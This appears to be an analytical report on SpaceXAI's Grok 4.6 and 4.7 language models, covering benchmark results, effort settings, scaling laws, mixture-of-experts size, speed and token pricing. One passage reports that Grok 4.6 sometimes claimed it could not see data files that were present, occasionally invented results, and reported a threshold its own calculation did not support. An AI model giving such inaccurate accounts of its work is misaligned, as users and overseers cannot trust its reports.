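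SpaceXAI left its weakest comparison, SWE-Marathon, out of the launch table. The benchmark consists of software projects that can take hours and millions of tokens. On version 1.1, SpaceXAI lists Grok 4.6 at 31.9%, Opus 5 at 50% and the older Opus 4.8 at 48.8%. In July it had published results from an earlier version, on which Grok 4.5 led Opus 4.8. The launch post presented Grok 4.6 as a model for long-running agents, but its benchmark scores support that much better for office work than for software.

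### Tests by other organizations

Outside firms ran most of the tests in SpaceXAI's table, so the numbers are more trustworthy than a company's own measurements, but SpaceXAI chose which tests and rivals to show. Artificial Analysis confirms the Index score of 61 but ranks Grok 4.6 behind both Opus 5 and Fable 5. In the same report, Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% on 𝜏³-Banking, the customer-service test, just below Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%.

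Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published its assessment of Grok 4.6 on launch day. *Grok 4.6 is now available in Devin* (2026) placed the model above Sol and behind only Opus 5 and Fable 5 on FrontierCode, a benchmark Cognition runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark tests whether a fix to a real open-source project is good enough for the project to accept. Hidden tests check that the code works, and criteria written by the project's maintainers cover matters such as style and unnecessary changes. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Cognition also praised Grok 4.6 for exploring code thoroughly and finding the root of a problem before changing anything. Cognition competes with Cursor, but it was also offering Grok 4.6 to its own customers.

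Grok 4.6 ranked slightly lower on another coding test, from the community behind the web framework Ruby on Rails. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave each model three attempts at each of 21 tasks, at its default effort level. Grok 4.6 completed 52 of 63 runs, one fewer than Sol. Opus 5 completed 58, and Kimi K3 and Fable 5 completed 57 each. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they advise treating the scores as 21 observations with about five points of noise. The one-run difference between Grok 4.6 and Sol therefore means little, but the nine-point gap to Opus 5 is more likely to be real.

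Vals AI, which tests models on professional work, ranks Grok 4.6 sixth of 46 models on its own composite score, at 71.82% with a margin of 0.75 points. Together, these results put Grok 4.6 near Sol and below Opus 5, about where Artificial Analysis placed it.

The most detailed outside study, LatchBio's *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model*, examined 1,716 runs on short biological data-analysis tasks and found Grok 4.6 about as accurate as Opus 5 and Sol. LatchBio makes software for biological data. In one task, Grok 4.6 grouped thousands of measurements by the eight donors they came from and correctly found no significant genes. Grok 4.5 had treated the measurements as independent and wrongly found ten significant genes in every attempt.

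LatchBio also found new faults. In more than 10% of runs, Grok 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it could not see the data, though the files were there and it had sometimes already listed them. It then occasionally invented a result. In other runs, it reached a defensible answer but abandoned it after further reasoning. In one case, its calculation pointed to a threshold of 800, but it reported 100. Grok 4.6 also did worse than Grok 4.5 on SpatialBench, one of LatchBio's sets of tasks.

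### What further training added at the same size

Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 make a cleaner comparison than V8 and V9, which differed in size, data and chips. By Musk's figures, the number of parameters stayed the same from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, so the five-point gain on the Index came from further training. SpaceXAI changed all three stages of training and published no scores from between stages, so it is unknown which part produced the gain.

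The pattern of gains suggests that the RL mattered. SpaceXAI reports that scores rose from 33.2% to 40.9% on CADGenBench, a design test on which Grok 4.6 beat both Opus 5 and Sol, and from 29.7% to 37.2% on its internal kernel test. Both tests match environments that SpaceXAI built for training. Terminal-Bench's developers also found that Grok 4.6 tied for second in engineering on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top two places in every other field. Some abilities outside the focus of that training got worse. Accuracy on DeepSearchQA, which requires searching for and combining information, fell from 85.3% to 81.6%, and the share of unsupported claims on an internal factual test rose from 0.98% to 1.7%.

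Grok is not the only model to have made large gains at a fixed size. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that training on fewer than 1,000 expert-labeled tasks nearly doubled one openly available model's score on APEX-Agents. That model was weaker and had more room to improve, but the result shows how much training on the right kind of work can improve a model without adding parameters.

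Grok 4.6 also reasons at much greater length than Grok 4.5, though the two models are the same size. LatchBio measured five to eight times as much reasoning text on the typical task, and the average cost of an Index task more than doubled. The additional training therefore seems to have raised scores partly by getting the model to use more computation on each problem.

### Effort levels, context window and availability

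Grok 4.6 added an xhigh reasoning effort setting above low, medium and high. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation, gives its purpose as "maximum reasoning depth". High remains the default, so SpaceXAI's launch table does not show the model at full effort. The model card reports modest gains from xhigh in coding, from 69.9% to 70.8% on CursorBench and from 65.9% to 67% on DeepSWE, and a larger gain on EEBench, a test of circuit design, from 53% to 60%. On 𝜏³-Banking, however, Artificial Analysis now lists a lower score at xhigh, 43.3%, than the 50.7% it measured at high in August.

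Grok 4.6's context window stayed at 500,000 tokens. Google Cloud lists the limit as 524,288 tokens, while Microsoft's Foundry service offers a preview limited to 200,000 tokens.

At launch, Grok 4.6 was available on every Cursor plan, in Grok Build, and through SpaceXAI's service for developers. It cost the same per token as Grok 4.5, and a faster version cost twice as much. Grok 4.5 also remained available in Cursor, according to the company's *Grok 4.6 is now Live!*. Grok 4.6 was not yet available on the Grok website, in the mobile apps or in Grok on X, so the first users were mostly programmers and businesses.

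AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) announced the model for ordinary cloud customers on August 19, and Google Cloud released it on August 21. On August 28, AWS (2026) added it to GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government agencies and their contractors, with the full 500,000-token context window and all four effort levels.

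## Grok 4.7 as released on September 21, 2026

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21, 2026, forty days after Grok 4.6. The launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026), presents it as the company's most capable model for coding and office work. The post mentions a "new, larger base model" but gives no parameter count. The commonly cited figure of 2.1 trillion comes from Musk's July announcement.

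### What changed in training

Grok 4.6 extended Grok 4.5, so both models share a base model. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, notes that AI developers often reuse a base model across releases. For Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI restarted training from the first stage. It could not simply copy over Grok 4.6's later training, because that training adjusted Grok 4.6's own parameters, but it could reuse the worked examples, the practice tasks and the programs that grade them.

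The RL run was longer than Grok 4.6's and used harder tasks, many of which take hours to complete. If each attempt earns a single reward at the end, longer tasks give far less feedback for the same computing time. A machine that runs one attempt at a time can finish 144 ten-minute attempts in a day, but only four six-hour attempts. A single reward also does not identify which of several hundred steps went wrong.

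The reason to accept this drawback is that small errors add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, it will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks but only 13% of 200-step tasks. If it corrects half of its mistakes, it will complete 37% of the 200-step tasks. Real tasks are more complicated, but the example shows why SpaceXAI put so much emphasis on Grok 4.7 checking its own work. The company did not explain how it trained that skill. Training on long tasks may have taught much of it, since a model that checks its results would earn more reward on them.

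SpaceXAI also reports that Grok 4.7 is better at managing long contexts, although the window is still 500,000 tokens. The record of a task that runs for hours can exceed that limit. Grok's software can then replace older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Cross (2026) warns in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* that a detail that seemed minor when the model wrote the summary may matter many steps later.

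SpaceXAI also trained Grok 4.7 to work with Grok Bot, its software for running Grok as an assistant, and says this training made the model better at conversation and general office work. According to Deutscher, Grok Bot lets the model divide a large job among several agents, which work in parallel and check each other's output.

### The launch results

In its main table, SpaceXAI compares Grok 4.7 with Grok 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a newer version of Fable 5. Grok 4.7 ran at xhigh effort on every test except DeepSWE, where it ran at high. Grok 4.6 ran at high effort on every test, and the other two models ran at max.

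| Test | What it measures | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (%) | Long coding tasks | 46.3 | 40.4 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (%) | Long software projects | 71.0 | 65.2 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| EEBench (%) | Electrical engineering | 64.0 | 53.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
| AA-Briefcase 1.1 (Elo) | Office work that takes many hours | 1657 | 1546 | 1487 | 1678 |
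| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (%) | Long jobs done by typing commands | 38.0 | 20.3 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
| Harvey LAB (%) | Complete pieces of legal work | 19.6 | 15.8 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| HealthBench Professional (%) | Clinical reasoning | 56.7 | 48.5 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

Grok 4.7 improved on Grok 4.6 in every row. It beat Sol on five of the seven tests and Fable 5.1 on three, but it beat both only on EEBench and Harvey LAB. It led Sol by only 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench and Fable 5.1 by only one point on DeepSWE. SpaceXAI's DeepSWE figure for Grok 4.6 fell from 65.9% in August to 65.2% in this table, so differences of that size can appear without any change in the model.

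Grok 4.7's largest gain came on Terminal-Bench, where it solved nearly twice as many tasks as Grok 4.6. Such programming tasks had been Grok 4.6's clearest weakness, and they resemble the long tasks that SpaceXAI emphasized in the new RL run. Grok 4.7 caught up with Sol but remained 20 points behind Fable 5.1. On AA-Briefcase, the other test of many-hour work, it gained 111 points over Grok 4.6, which implies that Grok 4.7 would win about 65% of direct comparisons with Grok 4.6.

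CursorBench changed between the two releases. Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% on edition 3.2 but only 40.4% on edition 4.0, which has longer tasks, and went from leading Sol by almost three points to trailing it by one. Grok 4.7 regained the lead over Sol. By September, however, SpaceX owned Cursor, so this was the company's own test. Fable 5.1 led Grok by more than five points, which suggests that the test is not simply biased towards Grok, but outsiders have less reason to rely on it than on the other benchmarks.

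Grok 4.7's most striking lead is on Harvey LAB, but its gain over Grok 4.6 is only 3.8 points, or four or five of the test's 120 tasks. Results like this can be unstable. Fable 5.1 completed about five fewer tasks than the older Fable 5, which scored 11.3% in August. Since one missed criterion fails a task, a slight change in how thorough a model is can move its score considerably. Grok 4.7's lead of about 15 tasks over Fable 5.1 is too large to dismiss as this kind of variation.

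Grok 4.7's score of 19.6% probably reflects a mix of tasks it completes nearly every time and tasks it almost never completes. Retrying the second kind would mostly waste money. Cross concludes from the score that a law firm should expect about five attempts for each success, but this assumes that every task has the same one-in-five chance of success on every attempt.

SpaceXAI also changed which tests it showed. The September table omits the Intelligence Index, which came first in the August table, along with APEX-Agents, APEX-SWE and FrontierCode. It also lacks a score for SWE-Marathon, a test of very long software projects on which Grok 4.6 had trailed Claude Opus 5 by 18 points. A new score there would have directly tested the claim that Grok 4.7 works better over many hours. Grok 4.7 accepts images as input, but Voss (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Handled 20% of Cyber Week AI Orders*, reported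 in late November that the company had released no new benchmark scores for image understanding.

### The gain at equal effort

The main table compares Grok 4.7 at its highest effort setting with Grok 4.6 at its second highest. Both models default to high, so the table shows what a customer would gain by both switching to Grok 4.7 and raising the effort setting. Measuring the improvement in the model alone requires running both at the same setting.

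The two models' DeepSWE scores are directly comparable because both are at high effort. Grok 4.7 scored 5.8 points higher than Grok 4.6. It also beat the 67% that SpaceXAI's August model card gave for Grok 4.6 at xhigh, a higher effort setting.

Grok 4.6 has scores at xhigh on four other tests. The EEBench score comes from the same model card, and the other three come from tests by Artificial Analysis. GDPval, the test of office assignments, appears in a separate chart in the launch post.

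| Test | Grok 4.7 (xhigh) | Grok 4.6 (high, launch post) | Grok 4.6 (xhigh) | Gain in launch post | Gain at equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (%) | 38.0 | 20.3 | 17.2 | 17.7 | 20.8 |
| AA-Briefcase 1.1 (Elo) | 1657 | 1546 | 1538 | 111 | 119 |
| EEBench (%) | 64.0 | 53.0 | 60 | 11 | 4 |
| GDPval (Elo) | 1695 | 1605 | 1661 | 90 | 34 |

Grok 4.7's gains on Terminal-Bench and AA-Briefcase do not shrink when Grok 4.6 runs at higher effort. They look slightly larger, but longer thinking probably did not make Grok 4.6 worse at command-line tasks. xAI did not name the harness behind each score in its launch post, and Artificial Analysis may have used a different one, which could easily account for a three-point difference. The safer conclusion is that extra effort did little for Grok 4.6 on these two tests, so the effort setting does not explain why Grok 4.7 beat it.

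On EEBench, running Grok 4.6 at xhigh would have produced seven of the eleven points advertised as Grok 4.7's gain, leaving only about a third of the gain attributable to the new model. It would also have put Grok 4.6 ahead of Fable 5.1.

Grok 4.7's gain on GDPval drops similarly, from 90 points to 34. Under the Elo formula, its expected share of wins over Grok 4.6 falls from 63% to 55%. This comparison is the least reliable of the four because the ratings change over time. Artificial Analysis rated Grok 4.6 at 1753 at high effort in August, but SpaceXAI's September chart lists it at 1605 at the same effort. The xhigh rating of 1661 is more recent than that chart, so part of the difference between 1605 and 1661 may be another shift in the scale. The true gain at equal effort is probably between 34 and 90 points.

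It is harder to tell how much of Grok 4.7's 5.9-point gain on CursorBench 4.0 comes from the higher effort setting. On edition 3.2, moving from high to xhigh raised Grok 4.6's score by 0.9 points. If the effect is similar on edition 4.0, about five of the 5.9 points would remain, though extra effort may help more on longer tasks. The launch post has no xhigh scores for Grok 4.6 on Harvey LAB or HealthBench Professional.

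These figures are evidence of a real improvement in long software and office work and a much smaller one in electrical engineering than SpaceXAI advertised. However, the same effort setting does not mean the same amount of computation. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that at high effort Grok 4.7 costs 47% more per Index task than Grok 4.6. Token prices are identical, so Grok 4.7 must be using more tokens.

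### The missing rival

OpenAI's newest model at the time was GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* dates its evaluation of Astra to September 3, eighteen days before Grok 4.7 came out. SpaceXAI had Astra's results for GDPval, AA-Briefcase and EEBench, which it showed in three smaller charts below the main table.

Those charts show mixed results for Grok 4.7. Deutscher reports that it scored below Astra on EEBench, so its lead in the main table depends on which rivals are included. On GDPval, Grok 4.7 led Astra by 153 points, enough to win about 71% of comparisons. Fable 5.1 scored higher than both, at 1735.

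None of the three charts covers programming. The launch post shows that Grok 4.7 roughly matched Sol on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, but not how either compared with the model OpenAI was then selling as its best. Claude Opus 5, which had led the Intelligence Index in August, is also missing from the main table and appears only in a chart of CursorBench scores against cost.

### Independent results on factual knowledge

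Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.7, and Cross reports the results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Grok 4.7 answered 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% for Grok 4.6. Its hallucination rate was 29%, down from 34% for Grok 4.6.

Cross takes the second figure to mean that the model produces false information "nearly one time in three". But the rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Out of 100 questions, Grok 4.7 got 47 right and about 15 wrong and declined to answer the remaining 38. The corresponding numbers for the two earlier models show a steady change:

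| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 |
| Grok 4.6 | 48 | 18 | 34 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47 | 15 | 38 |

Grok now responds more often that it does not know an answer. It gives about 40% fewer wrong answers than in July, but also slightly fewer right ones. Larger models usually give more of both, as Artificial Analysis noted in July. SpaceXAI may have trained Grok 4.7 to answer more cautiously, which would hide some of the new base model's knowledge. The test cannot show whether a model lacks a fact or has learned it but is not confident enough to state it.

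Higher effort is unlikely to explain the fall in wrong answers. Artificial Analysis now lists Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort with 46% accuracy and a hallucination rate of about 40%. These figures come from a revised edition of the test, so they are not directly comparable with earlier results, but they provide no evidence that more effort made Grok 4.6 hallucinate less.

### Where customers can use it

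Programmers could use Grok 4.7 on launch day in Cursor, in Grok Build and through SpaceXAI's developer service. SpaceXAI's launch list also included cloud platforms, other companies' coding programs and routers, which pass each request to one of many models. Cloud customers had waited a week or more for Grok 4.6. As in August, the list did not include the Grok website or mobile apps.

Grok 4.7 has the same basic price per token as Grok 4.6. Customers can pay 10% more to guarantee that their data is processed inside the United States, according to Digital Matters. A faster version costs twice as much and runs only in Cursor and Grok Build.

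Microsoft's products brought the model to more potential users. Digital Matters reports that GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, made Grok 4.7 available by default to most organizations. But in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with office documents and email, Grok stays off until a company's administrator turns it on.

The one early sign of consumer use comes from Forter, a company that screens online purchases for fraud. Voss cites Forter data showing that Grok agents placed 20% of the orders AI agents made during Cyber Week, the sales period around Thanksgiving. The headline attributes these orders to Grok 4.7, but the figure covers Grok agents in general. The 20% share shows that Grok competes well among AI shopping agents, but not how large that market is.

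### Rank in December 2026

Grok 4.7 is not among the leading models on the current Intelligence Index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5.0 on October 27, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so SpaceXAI's best model ranked no higher than seventh. Two and a half months earlier, Grok 4.6 had put SpaceXAI level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic on an older version of the index.

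Version 5.0 contains different tests, and the results for Grok 4.6 show which of them lowered its score. The table leaves out AA-Omniscience, which has a weight of 15% and combines two scores.

| Test (weight in version 5.0) | Highest score in October | Grok 4.6 (xhigh) | Grok 4.7 (launch post) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase 1.1 (15%) | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 1812 | 1538 | 1657 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) | Claude Opus 5.5: 46% | 19.8% | – |
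| Terminal-Bench-Science (15%) | GPT-6 Astra: 63% | 2.9% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 67% | 17.2% | 38.0% |
| CritPt v2, hard questions (10%) | GPT-6 Astra: 72% | 40.0% | – |
| HLE-Diamond (10%) | Claude Opus 5.5: 68% | 21.5% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (5%) | Gemini 4 Argon: 78% | 67.0% | – |
| GDP.pdf (5%) | Muse Wonder Full: 33% | 17.2% | – |

Grok 4.6 comes closest to the leader on AutomationBench-AA, which tests work in business software and counts for only 5%. Its worst result is on Terminal-Bench-Science, where models carry out scientific research by typing commands. It completed two of the 70 tasks, or 2.9%. It is also far behind the leader on CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions, and HLE-Diamond, a broad test of reasoning and expert knowledge. SpaceXAI had focused Grok 4.6's training on engineering and office work.

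The weights also put Grok 4.7's total at roughly 34 or 35. They reproduce Grok 4.6's published total of 31 when applied to its scores. Replacing its AA-Briefcase and Terminal-Bench results with Grok 4.7's launch scores adds three points, and Grok 4.7's lower hallucination rate adds about half a point if it carries over to the revised knowledge test. The estimate does not include any improvement on the other six tests.

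Those six tests have a combined weight of 60%, and Grok 4.6 averages 23% on them. Grok 4.7 would need to average about 49% to match Gemini 4 Argon's score of 50, or about 39% to reach 44, Artificial Analysis's median for comparable models. Grok 4.7 roughly doubled its predecessor's score on Terminal-Bench, so a large improvement on some of the other tests is plausible, but doubling the average across science, coding and document work is much less plausible. Grok 4.7 most likely ranks near or below the middle of its price class, well ahead of Grok 4.6 and well behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

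Grok 4.7 ranks higher in the kinds of work SpaceXAI emphasized. Its AA-Briefcase rating at launch was 155 points below Claude Sonnet 5.5's leading score in October, which implies that Grok 4.7 would win about 29% of direct comparisons with that model. It scored 38% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a little over half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's score.

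## What a larger model changes in ability, speed and cost

Musk says Grok 4.7 has 2.1 trillion parameters, 40% more than Grok 4.6's 1.5 trillion. That increase alone should improve the base model only a little. Its effect on speed depends largely on the number of active parameters, which SpaceXAI has not published. The price per token stayed the same, but Grok 4.7 uses more tokens, so its tasks cost more.

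### What 40% more parameters should do for ability

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how well a base model will do from its size and the amount of text it learns from. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), a team at Google's AI lab DeepMind, fitted the best-known one to more than 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the model the team trained with its help:

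L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the penalty for limited size and B/D^b is the penalty for limited data. A and B are constants, and the exponents a and b determine how fast the penalties shrink as N and D grow.

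Hoffmann's team estimated that a is about 0.34, so multiplying N by 1.4 divides the size penalty by 1.4^0.34, or about 1.12, a cut of about 11%. By the same formula, tripling the number of parameters from V8 to V9 cut the penalty by 31%.

The penalty is already small at 1.5 trillion parameters. With the team's other estimates (E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, b = 0.28), it falls from 0.029 at that size to 0.026 at 2.1 trillion, out of a total loss of about 1.8. The larger model would typically give the correct next token a probability about 0.3% higher than the smaller one.

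More text could have helped as much or more. If the smaller model learned from 20 trillion tokens, a number chosen only for illustration, then under the 2022 fit 40% more text would lower the loss about twice as much as 40% more parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the same data in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got exponents of about 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data. With their constants, both changes lower the loss by about the same amount, and 40% more parameters still reduces the size penalty by 11%.

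A small improvement in prediction can matter more on a long task. If one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets 99% of steps right would complete 13% of 200-step tasks. If its mistakes also fell by 11%, it would complete 17%. But the scaling law doesn't guarantee that mistakes fall by the same percentage as the size penalty.

The Chinchilla law is also old, and it was fitted to a different kind of model. Those models had at most about 16 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth of Grok 4.5's total. They used every parameter for every token, while Grok 4.5 is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

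### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model processes each token through a stack of layers, many of which contain a set of experts. In each of these layers, a router scores every expert for the token, sends the token to the highest-scoring few and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the higher scores. The router in the next such layer selects experts separately. Training adjusts the routers along with the experts, so engineers do not have to decide in advance what each expert will do.

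Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 95 billion of them, about 4%, for each token, which takes around 190 billion operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would need 4.8 trillion.

The share of its parameters that a model uses per token varies between models. Cursor's earlier coding model, Composer 2.5, has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token, or about 3%, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Qwen3.8 Max is 2.3 times as large as Composer 2.5 but does three times as much computation per token.

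Grok 4.7's total parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation it needs, because the ratio of active to total parameters varies between models. At Qwen's ratio, Grok 4.6 would have about 59 billion active parameters and Grok 4.7 about 83 billion. But at Composer's lower ratio, Grok 4.7 would have about 65 billion, only 9% more than Grok 4.6 at Qwen's ratio. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody outside the company knows the ratio for either Grok.

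Memory use, however, depends on the total number of parameters, because idle experts must stay loaded in case the next token needs them. At one byte per parameter, Grok 4.6 takes up 1.5 terabytes and Grok 4.7 takes up 2.1. With 192 gigabytes of memory per chip, Grok 4.6 needs at least 8 chips and Grok 4.7 at least 11, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Companies can store both models' parameters more compactly, but Grok 4.7 would still take up 40% more memory than Grok 4.6.

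Newer scaling laws treat total and active parameters separately. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar et al., 2025) found that, for a fixed amount of training computation, the loss of mixture-of-experts models generally fell as the total number of parameters rose and the active share shrank. Extra experts can therefore improve a model even when the computation per token does not increase.

Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured how large this benefit is. They trained more than 300 models and used the results to design a mixture-of-experts model with about 17 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active. It matched a conventional model with 6.1 billion parameters, a size between its active and total counts, when both were trained on the same trillion tokens, and it used less than a seventh of the computation.

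This means 1.5 trillion is too large a figure to use for Grok in the Chinchilla formula. The 11% estimate still holds if SpaceXAI increased the total and active parameter counts together, because the correction would be roughly the same for both models and cancel out. If SpaceXAI only added experts and kept the active count the same, the gain from size was probably smaller, but the model would be cheaper to run.

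### Speed

In July, Musk wrote that Grok 4.7 would be "slightly slower to serve" than Grok 4.6. In September, SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.7 as "served at the same price and speed" but did not give its speed in tokens per second.

A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to read the active parameters from memory. If the active count had grown by 40% and nothing else had changed, a model that wrote 76 tokens per second could slow to about 54. Neither Musk's description nor SpaceXAI's fits a slowdown that large. Either the active count grew by less than the total, or SpaceXAI compensated with more chips per copy of the model or better software. Some slowdown would be unsurprising even with the same active count, because servers process many users' tokens together, those tokens need different experts, and a larger set of experts means more memory to read and more traffic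 between chips.

Speed measurements of Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, which are the same size, vary too much for a slight change to stand out. xAI gave Grok 4.5's speed at launch as 80 tokens per second, while Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* reported an independent measurement of about 90. Artificial Analysis now lists 73. For Grok 4.6, it lists 69 to 78 at high and xhigh effort, and 85 at low effort.

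Even when only high and xhigh effort are counted, Grok 4.6's highest measured speed is 13% above its lowest, though the model didn't change. A 5% slowdown in Grok 4.7 could easily go unnoticed within that variation, so Musk and SpaceXAI may both have been right.

SpaceXAI also sells a fast version of Grok 4.7, with twice the output speed at twice the price. Franzen (2026), in *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing*, noted on launch day that the company had not given its speed in tokens per second and that no independent measurements were available yet. If the standard version runs at about 76 tokens per second, the fast one should reach about 150.

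How long a user waits for a result depends at least as much on the number of tokens a model writes as on its speed. Artificial Analysis reports that Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort writes 76 tokens per second and takes an average of 12.8 minutes per task on the current Intelligence Index, which works out to about 58,000 output tokens per task. A model that wrote twice as many tokens at the same speed would take almost 26 minutes. Slowing Grok 4.6 by 5% would add about 40 seconds.

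### How the price rules work

Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens at the standard rate. These prices don't show what SpaceXAI spends on running each model, because it could have kept them steady by accepting a lower profit, and it had reason to do so while its rivals were cutting theirs. Between August and September, the list price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from $5 to $4 per million input tokens and from $30 to $20 per million output tokens. Franzen's price table now lists the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna at 20 cents and $1.20. An exchange of 100,000 input and 10,000 output tokens cost 16 cents with Luna in July and now costs about 3 cents, but it still costs 26 cents with Grok. Qwen3.8 Max has the same prices as Grok.

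Agentic tasks make the bill harder to predict, because the program that runs the agent sends the record of its work so far with every call. SpaceXAI's servers can store the results of processing recent text, and customers pay less for these cached tokens. SpaceXAI's documentation lists cached input for Grok 4.6 at 50 cents per million tokens. Artificial Analysis says this rose from 30 cents for Grok 4.5, although its July article gave 50 cents for that model too. It now lists an average price of $1.21 for Grok 4.5, based on seven parts cached input, two parts fresh input and one part output, which is correct only if cached input was 30 cents. The price of cached input therefore apparently rose by two-thirds, while the headline price stayed the same.

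All rates double when a single prompt passes 200,000 tokens, and Digital Matters notes that this includes the output rate. A prompt of 190,000 fresh tokens with a 5,000-token answer costs 41 cents, and raising the prompt to 210,000 tokens increases the cost to 90 cents.

Suppose a coding agent finishes a task in ten calls. The first call sends 5,000 input tokens, and each later call sends 10,000 more than the one before, for a total of 500,000. Each call returns 1,000 output tokens. Without caching, the input costs $1.00 and the output costs 6 cents, for a total of $1.06. The table varies the number of calls and the amount of output. Its last column assumes that everything sent in one call is cached for the next.

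| Run | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | 500,000 | 10,000 | $1.06 | $0.45 |
| 10 calls, twice the output | 500,000 | 20,000 | $1.12 | $0.51 |
| 20 calls | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | $4.12 | $1.41 |
| 25 calls | 3,125,000 | 25,000 | $8.68 | $2.75 |

Doubling the output adds only 6 cents if the program does not send the extra text back in later calls. Doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the uncached bill, because there are twice as many prompts and the average prompt is twice as long. The last five calls in the bottom row exceed 200,000 tokens, so they cost more than the first twenty combined. Compacting the older record can keep an agent's calls below that length.

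Artificial Analysis found the same pattern on AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects. Grok 4.6 averaged 53 turns per task and Claude Opus 5 averaged 103. A turn is one round in which the model responds and the harness carries out its commands. The test allows up to 500 turns, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Opus took about twice as many turns as Grok but used about four times as many input tokens, at roughly 2 billion compared with half a billion.

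Artificial Analysis presents those token counts as averages, but they look like totals for the whole test. Half a billion tokens over 91 tasks is 5.5 million per task, or about 104,000 per turn, which is plausible for this kind of work. At list prices and without caching, the input would cost about $11 per task for Grok and $110 for Opus. Opus's work was rated 138 points higher.

### Measured cost per task

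Artificial Analysis reports a model's average token cost per task in its Index. It combines token counts from each model's provider with current measurements of the provider's cache hit rate. The tests change with each Index version, so only costs on the same version are directly comparable.

| Model | Effort | Index version | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | high | 4.1 (July) | $0.31 |
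| Grok 4.6 | high | 4.1.1 (August) | $0.84 |
| Grok 4.6 | high | 4.3.2 (September) | $1.86 |
| Grok 4.7 | high | 4.3.2 (September) | about $2.73 |
| Grok 4.7 | xhigh | 4.3.2 (September) | $3.74 |
| Grok 4.6 | xhigh | 5.0.2 (December) | $4.68 |

Grok 4.6 at high effort cost more than twice as much per task in September as in August because the newer tests involve more work. The model and its prices did not change.

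The figures of 31 and 84 cents for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 also come from different versions of Artificial Analysis's tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, like Grok 4.5, each scored two points more in August than Artificial Analysis had reported on July 17. But version 4.1.1 mostly changed the grading, which does not affect token use, and the only test it corrected was the banking test. The higher price of cached input may explain part of the increase. In the ten-call example, it raises the bill from 37 to 45 cents, or about 22%. Most of the 2.7-fold rise therefore probably came from Grok 4.6 doing more work on each task, and none of it came from extra parameters.

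Grok 4.5 had been unusually economical. On Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents, it cost about $2.50 per task in Grok Build, while GPT-5.5 cost $5.07 and Fable 5 cost $11.80 in their makers' own programs. Artificial Analysis credits both low prices and low token use, but the saving over GPT-5.5 came entirely from token use. Grok 4.5 used 1.9 million tokens per task and GPT-5.5 used 6.2 million, which works out to $1.31 per million tokens for Grok 4.5 and $0.82 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's average price was probably lower because, in its longer runs, a larger share of the input was cached and billed at a discount.

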